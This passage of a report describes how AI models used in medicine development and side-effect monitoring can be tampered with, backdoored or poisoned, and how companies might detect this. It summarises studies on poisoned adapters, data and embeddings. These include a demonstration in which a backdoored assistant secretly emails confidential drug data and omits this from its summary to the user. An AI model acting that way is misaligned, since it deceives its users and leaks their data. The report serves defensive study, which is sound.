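# Detecting tampering and poisoning in AI models used to develop, make and monitor medicines

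## AI models in the life of a medicine and how they can be altered

Drug companies and medicines regulators use artificial intelligence at most steps from the first laboratory work on a compound to monitoring the finished medicine in patients. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that a computer has adjusted to fit examples. A company tests and approves a model before relying on it for regulated work. Tampering is any unauthorised change, after that approval, to the model or to the files and settings it runs with. Poisoning means corrupting training data, weights or stored documents so that the model learns or returns what an attacker wants. After either kind of change, a model can still pass its owner's tests, because the change may affect only a few kinds of input that the tests do not include.

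### From laboratory to market

Early in the life of a medicine, chemists and toxicologists want to know what a new molecule has in common with older ones. The Swedish Medical Products Agency provides EU regulators with a tool for this called SCHEMA, which the European Medicines Agency lists in its annual survey, the *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026). SCHEMA represents molecules as lists of numbers called embeddings, and assessors use it to apply safety findings from known compounds to new ones. Drug companies make similar comparisons when they choose which compounds to pursue.

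In clinical trials, models help to analyse tissue. One unnamed company described such a project in an interview for *AI Across the Medicines Lifecycle* (2025), a set of case studies commissioned by EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation. A pathologist normally gives each stained tumour slide a single score, but the company's model identified tissue structures and counted cell types on slides from a Phase 2 trial. This analysis took place after the trial and did not affect anyone's treatment. The team had trained the model on images bought from commercial suppliers and adjusted it after finding that those images differed from the trial's slides.

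Factories use models to sort deviations, which are incidents where production departs from the approved procedure. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes one such tool in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a November 2026 column in Pharmaceutical Online. The tool takes a description of the incident, asks the person who raised it a few questions, and proposes a risk class and the text of a corrective action. The quality team then approves or rejects the proposal.

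A company applying for permission to sell the medicine has to write thousands of pages. Applicants told EMA in 2025 that they use generative AI, or are exploring it, to draft submissions and answer queries. EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) makes close human supervision a condition of using AI for product information such as leaflets, because language models can produce text that is plausible but wrong.

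Pharmacovigilance, the collection and analysis of reports of suspected side effects, begins once patients take the medicine. Another company in the EFPIA study uses a model to check whether articles in medical journals mention one of the company's drugs and whether they report an adverse event. Staff who had screened the journals by hand compared the model's results with their own and reported that it saved time without loss of quality, though EFPIA gives no error rates.

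### The parts of a side-effect triage assistant

Suppose a company goes further and builds an assistant on a language model. The assistant takes in reports of suspected side effects, proposes how serious and urgent each one is, and attaches the relevant passages of product information. The example is invented, but EU regulators are exploring language models for pharmacovigilance with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, according to notes of a February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026).

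Suppose a report arrives about a patient who developed jaundice after the second dose. Search software turns the text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and searches a document store for passages with similar embeddings. It adds those passages and the report to a set of standing instructions. The tokenizer splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a table supplies an embedding for each token. The base model, whose weights the adapter has modified, processes these embeddings through its layers and produces a seriousness rating with a short justification. This process uses seven parts, and different people can change each of them.

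| Part | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The large pretrained model that supplies general language ability | The developer that trained it; a hosting provider; anyone with write access to the company's copy |
| Adapter | A small file of weight changes that fits the base model to triage | The company's data scientists; a contractor; the publisher of a downloaded adapter |
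| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens according to a vocabulary file | The model's publisher; engineers who package the model |
| Embedding table | Holds one embedding for each token | The same people as for the base model, since both usually sit in one file; anyone who trains the model further |
| Vector index | Stores document embeddings and the passages they stand for | Staff who load documents; anyone who can get a document into an automatic feed |
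| Prompt | Holds the standing instructions, such as the criteria for a serious reaction | Application developers; administrators with access to the settings |
| Serving software | Loads the files, runs the calculation and applies cut-offs | IT staff; cloud suppliers; maintainers of the software libraries |

The assistant's answers depend as much on the rest of the system as on the weights (the base model, the adapter and the embedding table), which are what people usually mean by "the model". Suppose the serving software sends every report with a seriousness score above 0.5 to a physician the same day. If somebody raises that cut-off to 0.9, a report with a score of 0.8 goes to the routine queue instead, without any change to the weights. The vector index is even more exposed to tampering because it has to change whenever the product information does, and employees who don't work in data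 science may update it every week.

An approval also covers a particular combination of parts. An adapter adds its numbers to the weights of whichever base model it is loaded onto, so using it with a version other than the one it was made for produces a different assistant. A tokenizer whose vocabulary no longer matches the rows of the embedding table also changes the assistant.

### How an adapter changes the weights

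A company can adapt a base model by training all of its weights further on a narrower set of examples, which produces a fine-tune. The cheaper way is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights as they were and trains a small correction to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular grids of numbers, or matrices. If W is one such matrix, the model runs with

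W' = W + (alpha/r)BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and alpha is a fixed number that sets how strongly the correction counts.

A common size for W is 4096 rows by 4096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B has 4096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the adapter needs 131,072 numbers for this matrix, about 0.8% as many as W. If a model has 32 layers and four adapted matrices of this size in each, the whole adapter holds 128 × 131,072 = 16,777,216 numbers, the same as a single W. At two bytes per number, the adapter file is about 34 megabytes, while a base model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes.

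Although the file is small, the correction can change every entry of W, because the product BA is also a 4096 by 4096 grid. The low rank limits how varied the correction can be, since all its rows are mixtures of the same 16 patterns. Such a correction is still enough to teach a model a new task, or something its owner does not want.

The value of alpha is often stored in a settings file, separate from the file that holds B and A. With alpha at 32 and r at 16, the model adds the correction at twice its stored size. A person who changes alpha to 64 raises that to four times, and the file that holds B and A stays the same. A digest, the short fingerprint that software computes from a file to show whether any bit has changed, would therefore have to cover the settings too. Engineers can also add the correction to W permanently and save the result as an ordinary set of full-size weights, which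 leaves no separate adapter to inspect.

### What approval means: GxP, validated state and change control

GxP is the family of good-practice rules for medicines. The x stands for the activity, as in good laboratory practice, good clinical practice for trials, good manufacturing practice (GMP) and good pharmacovigilance practice. For a computer system, the rules essentially require proving that it does its job and then making sure it continues to do so.

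This proof is called validation. (Machine-learning engineers use the word for the stage at which they compare and tune candidate models, and EMA's reflection paper warns about the double meaning.) A system is in a validated state when the company has tested and approved it for its intended use and nobody has changed it since without an assessment. Change control is the procedure that keeps it in that state. The person who wants to make a change describes it, a qualified colleague assesses what it could affect, and the company retests where necessary and records the decision.

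Annex 11 of the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines covers computerised systems, and regulators consulted on a stricter version in 2025. At the same time, they consulted on a draft Annex 22, which would add rules for AI models in manufacturing and allow only frozen, deterministic models in critical uses. Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026. EMA's inspectors wrote both drafts with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of inspectorates, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

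The draft revision of PIC/S's *Annex 11* applies change control to a system's configuration, hardware, software components, platform and operating system. On a plain reading, this covers every row of the table above, although the draft doesn't mention adapters, prompts or vector indexes. Periodic reviews should also find undocumented changes. These provisions apply regardless of motive. A company should consider how vulnerable its data are to "deliberate or indeliberate alteration, deletion or loss" and how likely it is to notice.

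The clause most relevant to tampering is a single sentence in PIC/S's *Annex 22*, which says that manufacturers should put a tested model under configuration control before using it and apply "effective measures" to detect any unauthorised change. It does not specify which measures count as effective. For an expert workshop in June and July 2026, EMA asked in *Good manufacturing practice* whether Annex 22 should address the protection of AI systems from tampering or whether Annex 11 already did so sufficiently.

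Change control applies when a model's use changes, as well as when its file changes. The journal-screening model in the EFPIA study was first used as a safety net, checking small medical information requests after a person had already decided about them. In its new use, the model makes the decision itself. The company built on the earlier validation but still ran a new risk assessment and a pilot. This was right, because a missed side effect is more serious when no person has made a judgement first.

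Both annexes cover only manufacturing, so the triage assistant falls outside them. EMA's reflection paper is more permissive about pharmacovigilance than about trials. In a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind on which an approval rests, the company must freeze its models before anyone learns which patients received which treatment. Models that classify side-effect reports or score their severity may keep learning from new data, provided the company validates, monitors and documents them. This makes tampering harder to detect. Where the weights change legitimately every month, a changed digest is not enough on its own to indicate tampering, and somebody has to match each change to a record of who authorised it.

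### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger, such as a rare phrase, a product code or a small mark in the corner of an image. When the trigger is present, the model returns whatever the attacker trained it to return, for instance a rating of "not serious", but it behaves as its owner expects on all other inputs.

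Acceptance tests tend to miss this because the trigger rarely appears in ordinary reports. Suppose a company tests its triage assistant on 5,000 past reports, and the trigger occurs by chance in one ordinary report out of 100,000. The probability that none of the 5,000 contains it is 0.99999 to the power of 5,000, or about 95%. If one report does contain it, the model gets one more answer wrong and its accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points, which is too little to stop a release.

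Better test data give only limited protection against tampering. Under draft Annex 22, a test set should cover all common and rare variations within the intended use. This is a sound rule against accidental gaps in the data, but an attacker can choose a feature that no real report has ever contained and then submit a report that has it.

### Adversarial inputs and robustness

It is also possible to make an unaltered model fail by altering what goes into it. An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong. Adversarial robustness is the corresponding virtue: the output stays stable under small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. For a model f and an input x, this means

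f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the largest size under consideration.

For example, a camera photographs glass vials on a filling line, and a model accepts or rejects each vial. Every pixel has a brightness between 0 and 255. If ε is 2, no pixel may shift by more than two steps, a change no inspector would see. Suppose the model correctly rejects a vial with a hairline crack. If any pattern of shifts within this limit turns that "reject" into "accept", the model is not robust at this image. Random camera noise of the same size rarely changes the decision, because some shifts raise the defect score and others lower it, so their effects largely cancel. In a deliberate pattern, every pixel's shift lowers the score, and these small effects add up over a million pixels.

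A model that resists such attacks is not necessarily safe from tampering. The definition of robustness describes one fixed function f, and tampering replaces f with another function, to which the earlier robustness tests do not apply. The altered model may even meet the definition at every image in the test set, because a trigger can be a large and obvious change, far outside the small neighbourhood set by ε. A robust model can also be wrong, because robustness only requires its answers to be stable. A model that accepts every vial is perfectly robust for any ε. So is a triage assistant that somebody has trained to rate all liver injuries from one product as minor, as long as it does so consistently.

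### Four causes of the same wrong answer

A safety officer who finds that the assistant has rated a serious report too low sees only the wrong answer. The error could have arisen in any of four different ways, each of which leaves traces in a different place.

The model may have been poisoned before approval, through a supplier's training images, a contractor's adapter or a downloaded base model. In that case the company tested and approved the poisoned file, so every digest matches and change control finds no change. Any evidence is in the weights themselves or in the provenance, the checkable record of where the parts and data came from. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), issued jointly with the US Food and Drug Administration, include documentation of data sources that is detailed, traceable and verifiable. Such documentation helps an investigator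 trace a fault back to its source, but it does not show that the data were clean.

Alternatively, somebody may have altered the system after approval by swapping the adapter, editing the prompt, adding a document to the index or moving a cut-off. The running system then differs from the approved one, so comparing the two can reveal the change, provided the company recorded all seven parts at approval. An audit trail, the protected and time-stamped record of who changed what, when and why, may also show which account made the change.

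An attack through the inputs leaves the system exactly as the company approved it. The harmful content is in the input, such as an image with a deliberate pattern in it, or a side-effect report with a sentence that the language model treats as an instruction. Comparing files therefore can't reveal the attack, and the evidence is in the inputs, if the company has stored them. A document planted in the vector index also reaches the base model as text, but the index is part of the deployed system, so this counts as poisoning or tampering, depending on when the document was added.

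The model may also have degraded by accident. A lamp on the inspection line ages, a supplier changes the glass, or the company starts to use a sound model for work it wasn't built for. The deviation tool in Bhandari's column failed in this last way. During a periodic review, he and his client sorted several months of its results by site and noticed that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. The developers had trained the tool on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. Its incident descriptions lacked words such as "sterile" that the tool had learned to link to high risk, so some deviations that deserved a high rating didn't get one. The quality team had approved each of these ratings because each looked reasonable on its own.

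This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, and he gives no counts. It is still instructive because a backdoor aimed at that site would have produced the same pattern of good results overall, with one group of cases rated too low month after month. The reviewers could tell from the ratings that something was wrong, but they had to look at the training data to learn that it was an accident.

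## Poisoned fine-tunes and adapters

The deviation tool in Bhandari's column developed its blind spot from training data that nobody had tampered with. An attacker who can add examples to a training set can deliberately create a similar blind spot and choose where it falls. A handful of examples may be enough if the error depends on a trigger, but the attacker needs far more to make the error appear in every answer on a subject.

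### How a few examples teach a narrow rule

During training, a computer compares the model's answers with those in the training set and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. An example barely changes weights that don't affect the model's answer to it.

A stripped-down triage model shows why this helps an attacker. It computes a score

s = u + vt

where u sums up the signs of seriousness in a side-effect report, t is 1 if the report contains the trigger and 0 if it does not, and v is the weight on the trigger, which starts at zero. The model turns the score into a probability that the report is serious, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Under the usual training method, each example shifts v by an amount proportional to

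(y − p)t

where y is 1 if the training label is "serious" and 0 if it is "not serious".

For a clean report t is 0, so the shift is zero, and v stays the same however many clean reports there are. A poisoned example contains the trigger and has a false "not serious" label, so it pushes v down. Suppose a report of liver failure has u = 3, which gives a probability of about 95%. Once v has fallen to −6, the same report with the trigger scores −3, and the probability drops to about 5%. Without the trigger it still gets 95%, so accuracy on ordinary reports doesn't fall. The poisoned examples also change the weights behind u a little, but the clean examples correct this.

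A language model stores a backdoor across many weights that it also uses for other tasks, rather than in a separate weight for each trigger, so further training on clean data can weaken the backdoor. Even so, the simple model suggests that the number of poisoned examples should matter more than their share of the data, and experiments on real language models support this.

Without a trigger, the attacker needs many more poisoned examples, because poisoned and clean examples give conflicting labels to the same kind of report. If 1% of the liver-failure reports are falsely labelled as not serious, the best-fitting model gives such reports a 99% probability of being serious and still rates them as serious. The attacker would have to mislabel about half of them to change the rating.

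Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, put backdoors into two adapters for Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights. One adapter was for maths problems and the other for writing code. Adding poisoned examples equal to 1% or 2% of the ordinary training data was enough. For the maths adapter, which had about 800 ordinary examples, that would be 8 to 16. When asked about a certain company, the model with the poisoned maths adapter mentioned a different company in 92.5% of its answers, and with the clean adapter it never did. On a standard maths test the model scored 27.7% without an adapter, 30.2% with the clean one and 29.9% with the poisoned one, so a user who compared the poisoned adapter with the bare model would have seen an improvement.

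The same team imagined, but did not build, a medical version, an adapter that would answer health questions well while naming one drug brand whenever a particular symptom came up.

### Poisoned fine-tuning on medical tasks

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2025) describes the fullest medical experiment, which had no hidden trigger. The experiment started with 1,200 discharge notes from the intensive-care units of an American hospital. The tasks for each patient were to say whether the patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine, suggest a drug and list the diagnostic tests needed. For every note and task, GPT-4 wrote one normal answer and one harmful answer. The harmful answers argued against the vaccine on plausible medical grounds, prescribed ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin,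 or ordered several unnecessary scans.

The team used 1,000 notes for training and kept 200 for testing. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 through a commercial service, and used adapters to fine-tune six open models. One of the open models, PMC-Llama, had already received extra training on medical text. The table gives rates for five of the eight models, first after clean fine-tuning and then after poisoned fine-tuning.

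| Model | Recommends the vaccine | Recommends the dangerous drug pair | Recommends an ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 49.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 19.9% → 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 36.3% → 100% |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.0% → 1.5% | 1.5% → 91.0% | 23.9% → 90.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 23.9% → 84.6% |

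The other three models behaved similarly, and the poisoned models also gave harmful answers about patients from a separate collection of published case reports. Newer and larger models were no safer. Adding a malicious sentence to the standing instructions, without changing the weights, had comparable effects on most of the models. For example, the rate at which GPT-4 recommended vaccines fell from 100% to 4%.

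These effects required a large share of poisoned training data. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of harmful answers in the training set, the damage rose steadily. For CT scans and X-rays it levelled off at a share of around 75%, while for vaccination and ultrasound it was still rising beyond that. They attributed the large share needed to the complexity of the tasks, since the model had to produce a convincing justification as well as a wrong answer. The absence of a trigger is probably at least as important, because every clean answer about vaccination contradicted the poisoned ones, as in the liver-failure example without a trigger.

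It also means that a company would notice this kind of poisoning if it tested the task in question and knew what result to expect, since vaccine recommendations fell from 99.5% to 20.4%. The expected result can be hard to know, because even the models that nobody had attacked disagreed widely. GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient, and Llama-2 70B recommended it for only 8% of them.

General medical benchmarks were much less informative. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o for each task on poisoned answers alone and gave it three standard sets of medical questions. On MedQA, which tests clinical knowledge, the poisoned vaccine model scored 78.9% and its clean counterpart 81.9%. For the drug task the scores were 80.2% and 80.8%, and for the test-ordering task the poisoned model did slightly better than the clean one. Yang and colleagues call the differences negligible, which slightly understates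 them. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, the poisoned drug model scored 61.2% and the clean one 67.7%, a gap about three times the sampling error. But a buyer with only the poisoned model would have no reason to worry about 61.2%, because the clean test-ordering model scored 61.6%.

The weights did show a trace. For Llama-3.3 70B, the team compared adapters whose training sets contained 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned examples. They looked at the largest absolute value among the adapter's weights,

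L∞ = max |wᵢ|

and found that it tended to grow with the share of poison. The difference was clearer in the B matrices than in the A matrices. Shrinking the largest weights helped in some cases: the rate at which the model ordered unneeded X-rays fell from 100% to 72%, but tasks that were easier to poison improved less.

As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, a defender who downloads a single adapter can't tell whether its weights are unusually large without a clean adapter for the same task. The comparison also used training sets that were at least half poison, so it doesn't show whether a backdoor that needs only 1% would change the weights detectably.

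### Why a clean base model does not protect against a bad adapter

A company that thoroughly evaluates a base model and confirms by its digest that it is unaltered has still not checked the adapter. Those checks apply only to the base weights W, but the model that answers questions runs with W + (alpha/r)BA.

In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) demonstrated the problem in June for Origin, a security company. He imagined a researcher at a drug company who uses a local assistant with tools for sending email, searching and saving notes. The base model was a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. Kaplan trained an adapter on about 200 invented examples, half of them ordinary conversations about pharmacology. In the other half, confidential drug-discovery data appeared in the conversation and the assistant secretly passed it on. The trigger was therefore the subject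 of the conversation rather than a fixed phrase, so the researcher would set it off during ordinary work.

In Kaplan's example, the user asks for help with a section on a compound's stability and pastes in some unpublished measurements. The model first reasons in text that the chat window does not display, then sends one email containing the compound's code, the measurements and the project's name to an outside address that nobody has typed. It then writes the user a short summary that notes the compound's interactions and recommends another assay before the review, but does not mention the email. Kaplan had replaced the email tool with a dummy, so no message went out.

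In September, Red Hat, an American software company, reproduced the demonstration from Kaplan's published code and gave more exact figures. Its training set had 270 examples, 130 poisoned and 140 clean. The adapter held 8.8 million numbers, or 1.75% of the model, in a file of about 35 megabytes. Training took six and a half minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Red Hat first ran four prompts through the base model, which leaked nothing. It then loaded the adapter into the running server and repeated the prompts. The model now sent secret emails in response to the two prompts containing confidential data. It still handled the other two properly, answering a public pharmacology question and sending a message to the intended colleague. Some of the clean examples had taught the model to send legitimate email, so a tester who checked only whether the email function worked would have found no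 problem.

This backdoor should be easier to provoke in a test than one with a rare trigger, because confidential compound data are common in research laboratories and a tester could invent some in an afternoon. A validation plan that scores only the text of the answers would still pass the adapter. If the plan also records every tool call, it would reveal an email to an unknown recipient on the first suitable prompt.

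Four prompts on a very small model show that the attack is possible, but not how reliably it works. Kaplan calls the model deliberately weak and warns that results may vary. Both companies also have a commercial interest, since Origin sells a product that monitors what AI agents do on employees' computers and Red Hat sells a platform for running models.

### One backdoor in many adapters

Kaplan's adapter had one purpose. An attacker who wanted to reach many companies would need adapters for many kinds of work, each good enough for people to download. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) showed in *LoRATK*, a much expanded successor to the 2024 work on maths and coding adapters, that this takes less effort than it sounds. They trained a backdoor once, as a separate adapter, and combined its weights with those of existing useful adapters. The combination needed no further training and produced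 a single file that did the useful task and carried the backdoor.

An adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the medical question-answering benchmark MedQA, scored 65.0% on that test. Merging the backdoor into it lowered the score to 62.7% or 62.5%, depending on the method, and the backdoor worked about 98% of the time. Mixing poisoned examples into the training set from the start lowered the score only to 64.9%, but an attacker would have to repeat that work for every adapter.

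Results varied more on other tasks. With the same base model, a coding adapter's score fell from 43.7% to about 35%, a drop that a careful user might well notice. With Mistral-7B, one merging method preserved nearly all of the model's ability to answer everyday reasoning questions, but the backdoor worked only 73% of the time. In a model with 14 billion weights, the backdoor worked in about 97% of cases. The planted behaviours were hostile answers, refusals to answer, and compliance with requests that the model should have refused. None was a false statement about a medicine, so the 98% measures how well the backdoor survived merging, not medical misinformation.

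Only somebody who has the original adapter can tell that a MedQA score of 62.5% is a drop of two and a half points. A company that doesn't know an original exists has nothing to compare the score with. If the merged file is a copy of a public adapter with something added, comparing it with the original would expose the change at once.

Many adapters are available to copy. In May 2025, Liu and colleagues counted 848 for Llama-3.1-8B alone on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and 796 of them used low-rank adaptation. Such repositories still lack strong provenance, signing and automated checks for backdoors, according to *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a 2026 review of medical language models by Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues.

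Adapters that are harmless alone can be harmful together, so a company must test the exact combination it intends to run.

### Poison in the base model

A sound adapter doesn't guarantee a sound assistant either, because someone may have corrupted the base model. An attacker with write access to the model's weights can edit them directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes an attack that changed 1.1% of a model's weights to plant false biomedical facts, while the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. The paper tested the attack on 1,025 such facts. An attacker without write access can instead poison the pretraining data, since developers collect much of that text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

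Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated data poisoning in medicine in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. In a passage that Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes, they report replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which a language model could generate for five dollars. Harmful content in the trained model's output rose by 4.8%. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the model's results on standard language benchmarks did not change. The team also built a filter that checks a model's statements against a structured collection of medical knowledge. It caught 91.9% of the harmful statements, but about one in five of the statements it flagged was not harmful.

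An increase of 4.8% is far smaller than the effects of poisoned fine-tuning. This is consistent with the poison having no trigger, because the many accurate statements about vaccines in web text counteract it. But without a trigger, anyone who asked about vaccines could receive a harmful answer.

For backdoors with a trigger, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter much more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens, but the number of poisoned documents was 100, 250 or 500 regardless of model size. The simple backdoor was meant to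 make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

A hundred documents failed to plant the backdoor, but 250 succeeded in models of every size tested. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack, and the increase in the poisoned models exceeded 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. At that rate, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

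The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a drug company does. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The backdoor's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. A company that dilutes a contractor's data with a large quantity of its own therefore gains less protection than it might expect from the lower percentage of poisoned examples.

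The 250-document result does not show that so few documents can plant any behaviour in any model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than making it steal data, and that the models tested were far smaller than the leading ones. Developers also train a pretrained model through several more rounds before release, and Souly's team did not test whether the backdoor would survive them. In a separate experiment, they found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

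In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data. They then gave the models clean versions of the usual later training, which turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and an ordinary-looking detail of the user's request as the trigger, a model with 4 billion weights issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. At every size, the poisoned and clean models scored within a point of each other on general benchmarks.

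These models are smaller than most of those in the 2025 study, so the work extends the earlier result to more complex behaviour and to poisoning that survives later training, but not to larger models. A single run also suggests that complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. With 2,500 of them, ten times the number that had been enough for gibberish, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. However, that run used a rare string as the trigger, which was much less effective than the ordinary-looking detail even at the full 0.1% dose. Hu and colleagues did not try the more effective trigger at the lower dose, so how few documents it would need is still unknown.

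## Poisoned embeddings and document indexes

A backdoor from poisoned training usually spreads across many of a language model's weights. Embeddings offer an attacker smaller targets, and the triage assistant has three: the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each token; the vector index; and the embedding model, the part of the search software that turns a whole passage, image or molecule into a single embedding, or vector. People call all three "embeddings", but tampering with each leaves traces in a different place.

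### One altered row in the embedding table

The simplified triage model with the score s = u + vt had a separate weight for the trigger. The embedding table in a real language model works similarly, because the model uses each row only when the matching token appears. If the token is rare, an attacker can rewrite its row without changing how the model handles almost all ordinary text.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They then searched for a row of numbers for the trigger token that would push any sentence containing it towards one label. The later layers process this row like any other, but it affects the result far more than a real word's row does. On one set of reviews, the altered model gave the attacker's label to every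 sentence with the trigger, and its accuracy on normal sentences stayed at 92.55%. Retraining all the weights on poisoned examples also planted the backdoor, but it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on that set and five on another.

The attack worked almost as well with general text from Wikipedia as with film reviews, so keeping side-effect reports confidential would not protect a company's model. Further training on clean reviews left the backdoor in place, for the same reason that clean reports leave v unchanged in the simplified model. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) applies the same idea to models that several institutions train together without pooling their data.

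These were small classifiers that chose between a few labels. The result probably also applies when the assistant rates a report as "serious" or "not serious", since that is a similar task. Finding one row that makes a large model write a convincing false justification is probably harder.

This kind of tampering is easy to locate if the company has kept an approved copy of the table. Suppose the table has 50,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, and somebody has rewritten one row. The digest of the file no longer matches the digest from the approval, which shows that something has changed but not what. Software can then compare the running copy with the approved copy row by row to find the changed row. The vocabulary file shows which token that row belongs to, so the investigator has a probable trigger and can search past reports for it. A stored digest of each approved row would also be enough to locate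 the change. At 32 bytes each, these digests take up 1.6 megabytes, while the table itself takes up about 410 megabytes at two bytes per number.

Like a digest, the comparison can't detect poisoning that was already in the approved table. Fine-tuning all the weights can legitimately change thousands of rows, so the reference has to be a copy of the table made right after that training. An earlier copy wouldn't distinguish tampering from those legitimate changes.

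To check an embedding table of unknown history, Yang, Li and colleagues suggest inserting every rare word into a few test sentences and looking for one that makes the model give them all the same label. With 50,000 tokens and 20 sentences, this takes a million runs, which is reasonable for a small classifier but requires a lot of compute for a large language model. The test also works only if the trigger is rare. *SCOUT* (2025) describes three backdoors in fine-tuned models whose triggers are ordinary healthcare terms, which checks for odd-looking words miss. It proposes measuring how strongly each token pushes the model towards a particular label. An attacker would struggle to build such a backdoor by changing a common term's row in the embedding table, because the model would then misjudge every report that mentions the term.

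### Poisoned embedding models

Many companies download an embedding model instead of training one. An attacker can publish a poisoned model and promote it until others adopt it, as *DisarmRAG* (2025) points out. File formats that keep malicious code out of a download don't protect against this attack, because the poisoning is in the model's weights.

Comparing the rows of an embedding model's embedding table is not enough to detect tampering. *Apple of Sodom* (2022) swapped parts between a clean sentence-embedding model and a backdoored one. The backdoored layers still produced the malicious embeddings when they ran with the clean table, while the clean layers produced normal embeddings even with the poisoned table. A company therefore has to check the whole model file.

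In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) tested how a poisoned embedding model affects a system whose documents are all genuine. The system was an agent that writes its own search queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. They poisoned two widely used embedding models and asked 1,000 questions from each of two general-knowledge collections. They scored the answers by F1, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the correct answer's.

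Without the trigger, the poisoned models scored within two points of the originals. With the trigger in the question, scores fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points. On one collection, the original model scored 55.5 on clean questions and the poisoned one scored 54.0. On triggered questions, the poisoned model's score fell to 25.6 because the agent received irrelevant passages instead of the ones it needed. Other versions of the backdoor repeatedly returned one chosen document or prolonged the agent's search, adding time and expense. Xu and colleagues also weakened the traces that several detectors rely on while keeping the backdoor working, so a clean scan of a downloaded embedding model is weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

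In the triage assistant, such a backdoor could hide the current liver warning whenever a report mentions a certain product, and an auditor who read every passage in the index would find nothing wrong.

### How a search finds the nearest passages

To find relevant passages, the software compares the query's vector q with each stored vector d, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

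Here q · d is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖q‖ is the length of q. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The software returns the k passages with the highest values, where k is often five or ten.

Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. A report of jaundice has the vector (2, 1, 0), a passage on liver injury has (4, 1, 1) and a passage on storage temperature has (0, 1, 3). For the liver passage, q · d is 8 + 1 + 0 = 9 and the lengths are √5 and √18, so the cosine is 9/√90, or 0.95. For the storage passage, the cosine is 1/√50, or 0.14, so the search correctly ranks the liver passage higher.

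Suppose somebody plants a passage with the vector (1, 1, 1), which lies between the other two. Its cosine with the jaundice report is 0.77, the second-highest score. For a question about storage with the vector (0, 1, 2), the storage passage scores 0.99, the planted one 0.77 and the liver passage 0.32. A search that returns two passages therefore includes the planted one both times, even though it is never the best match.

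### Vectors that attract unrelated queries

With more entries per vector, a planted passage can take first place. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* Suppose that the query and the n stored vectors all have length 1, and let c be the average of the stored vectors. Then

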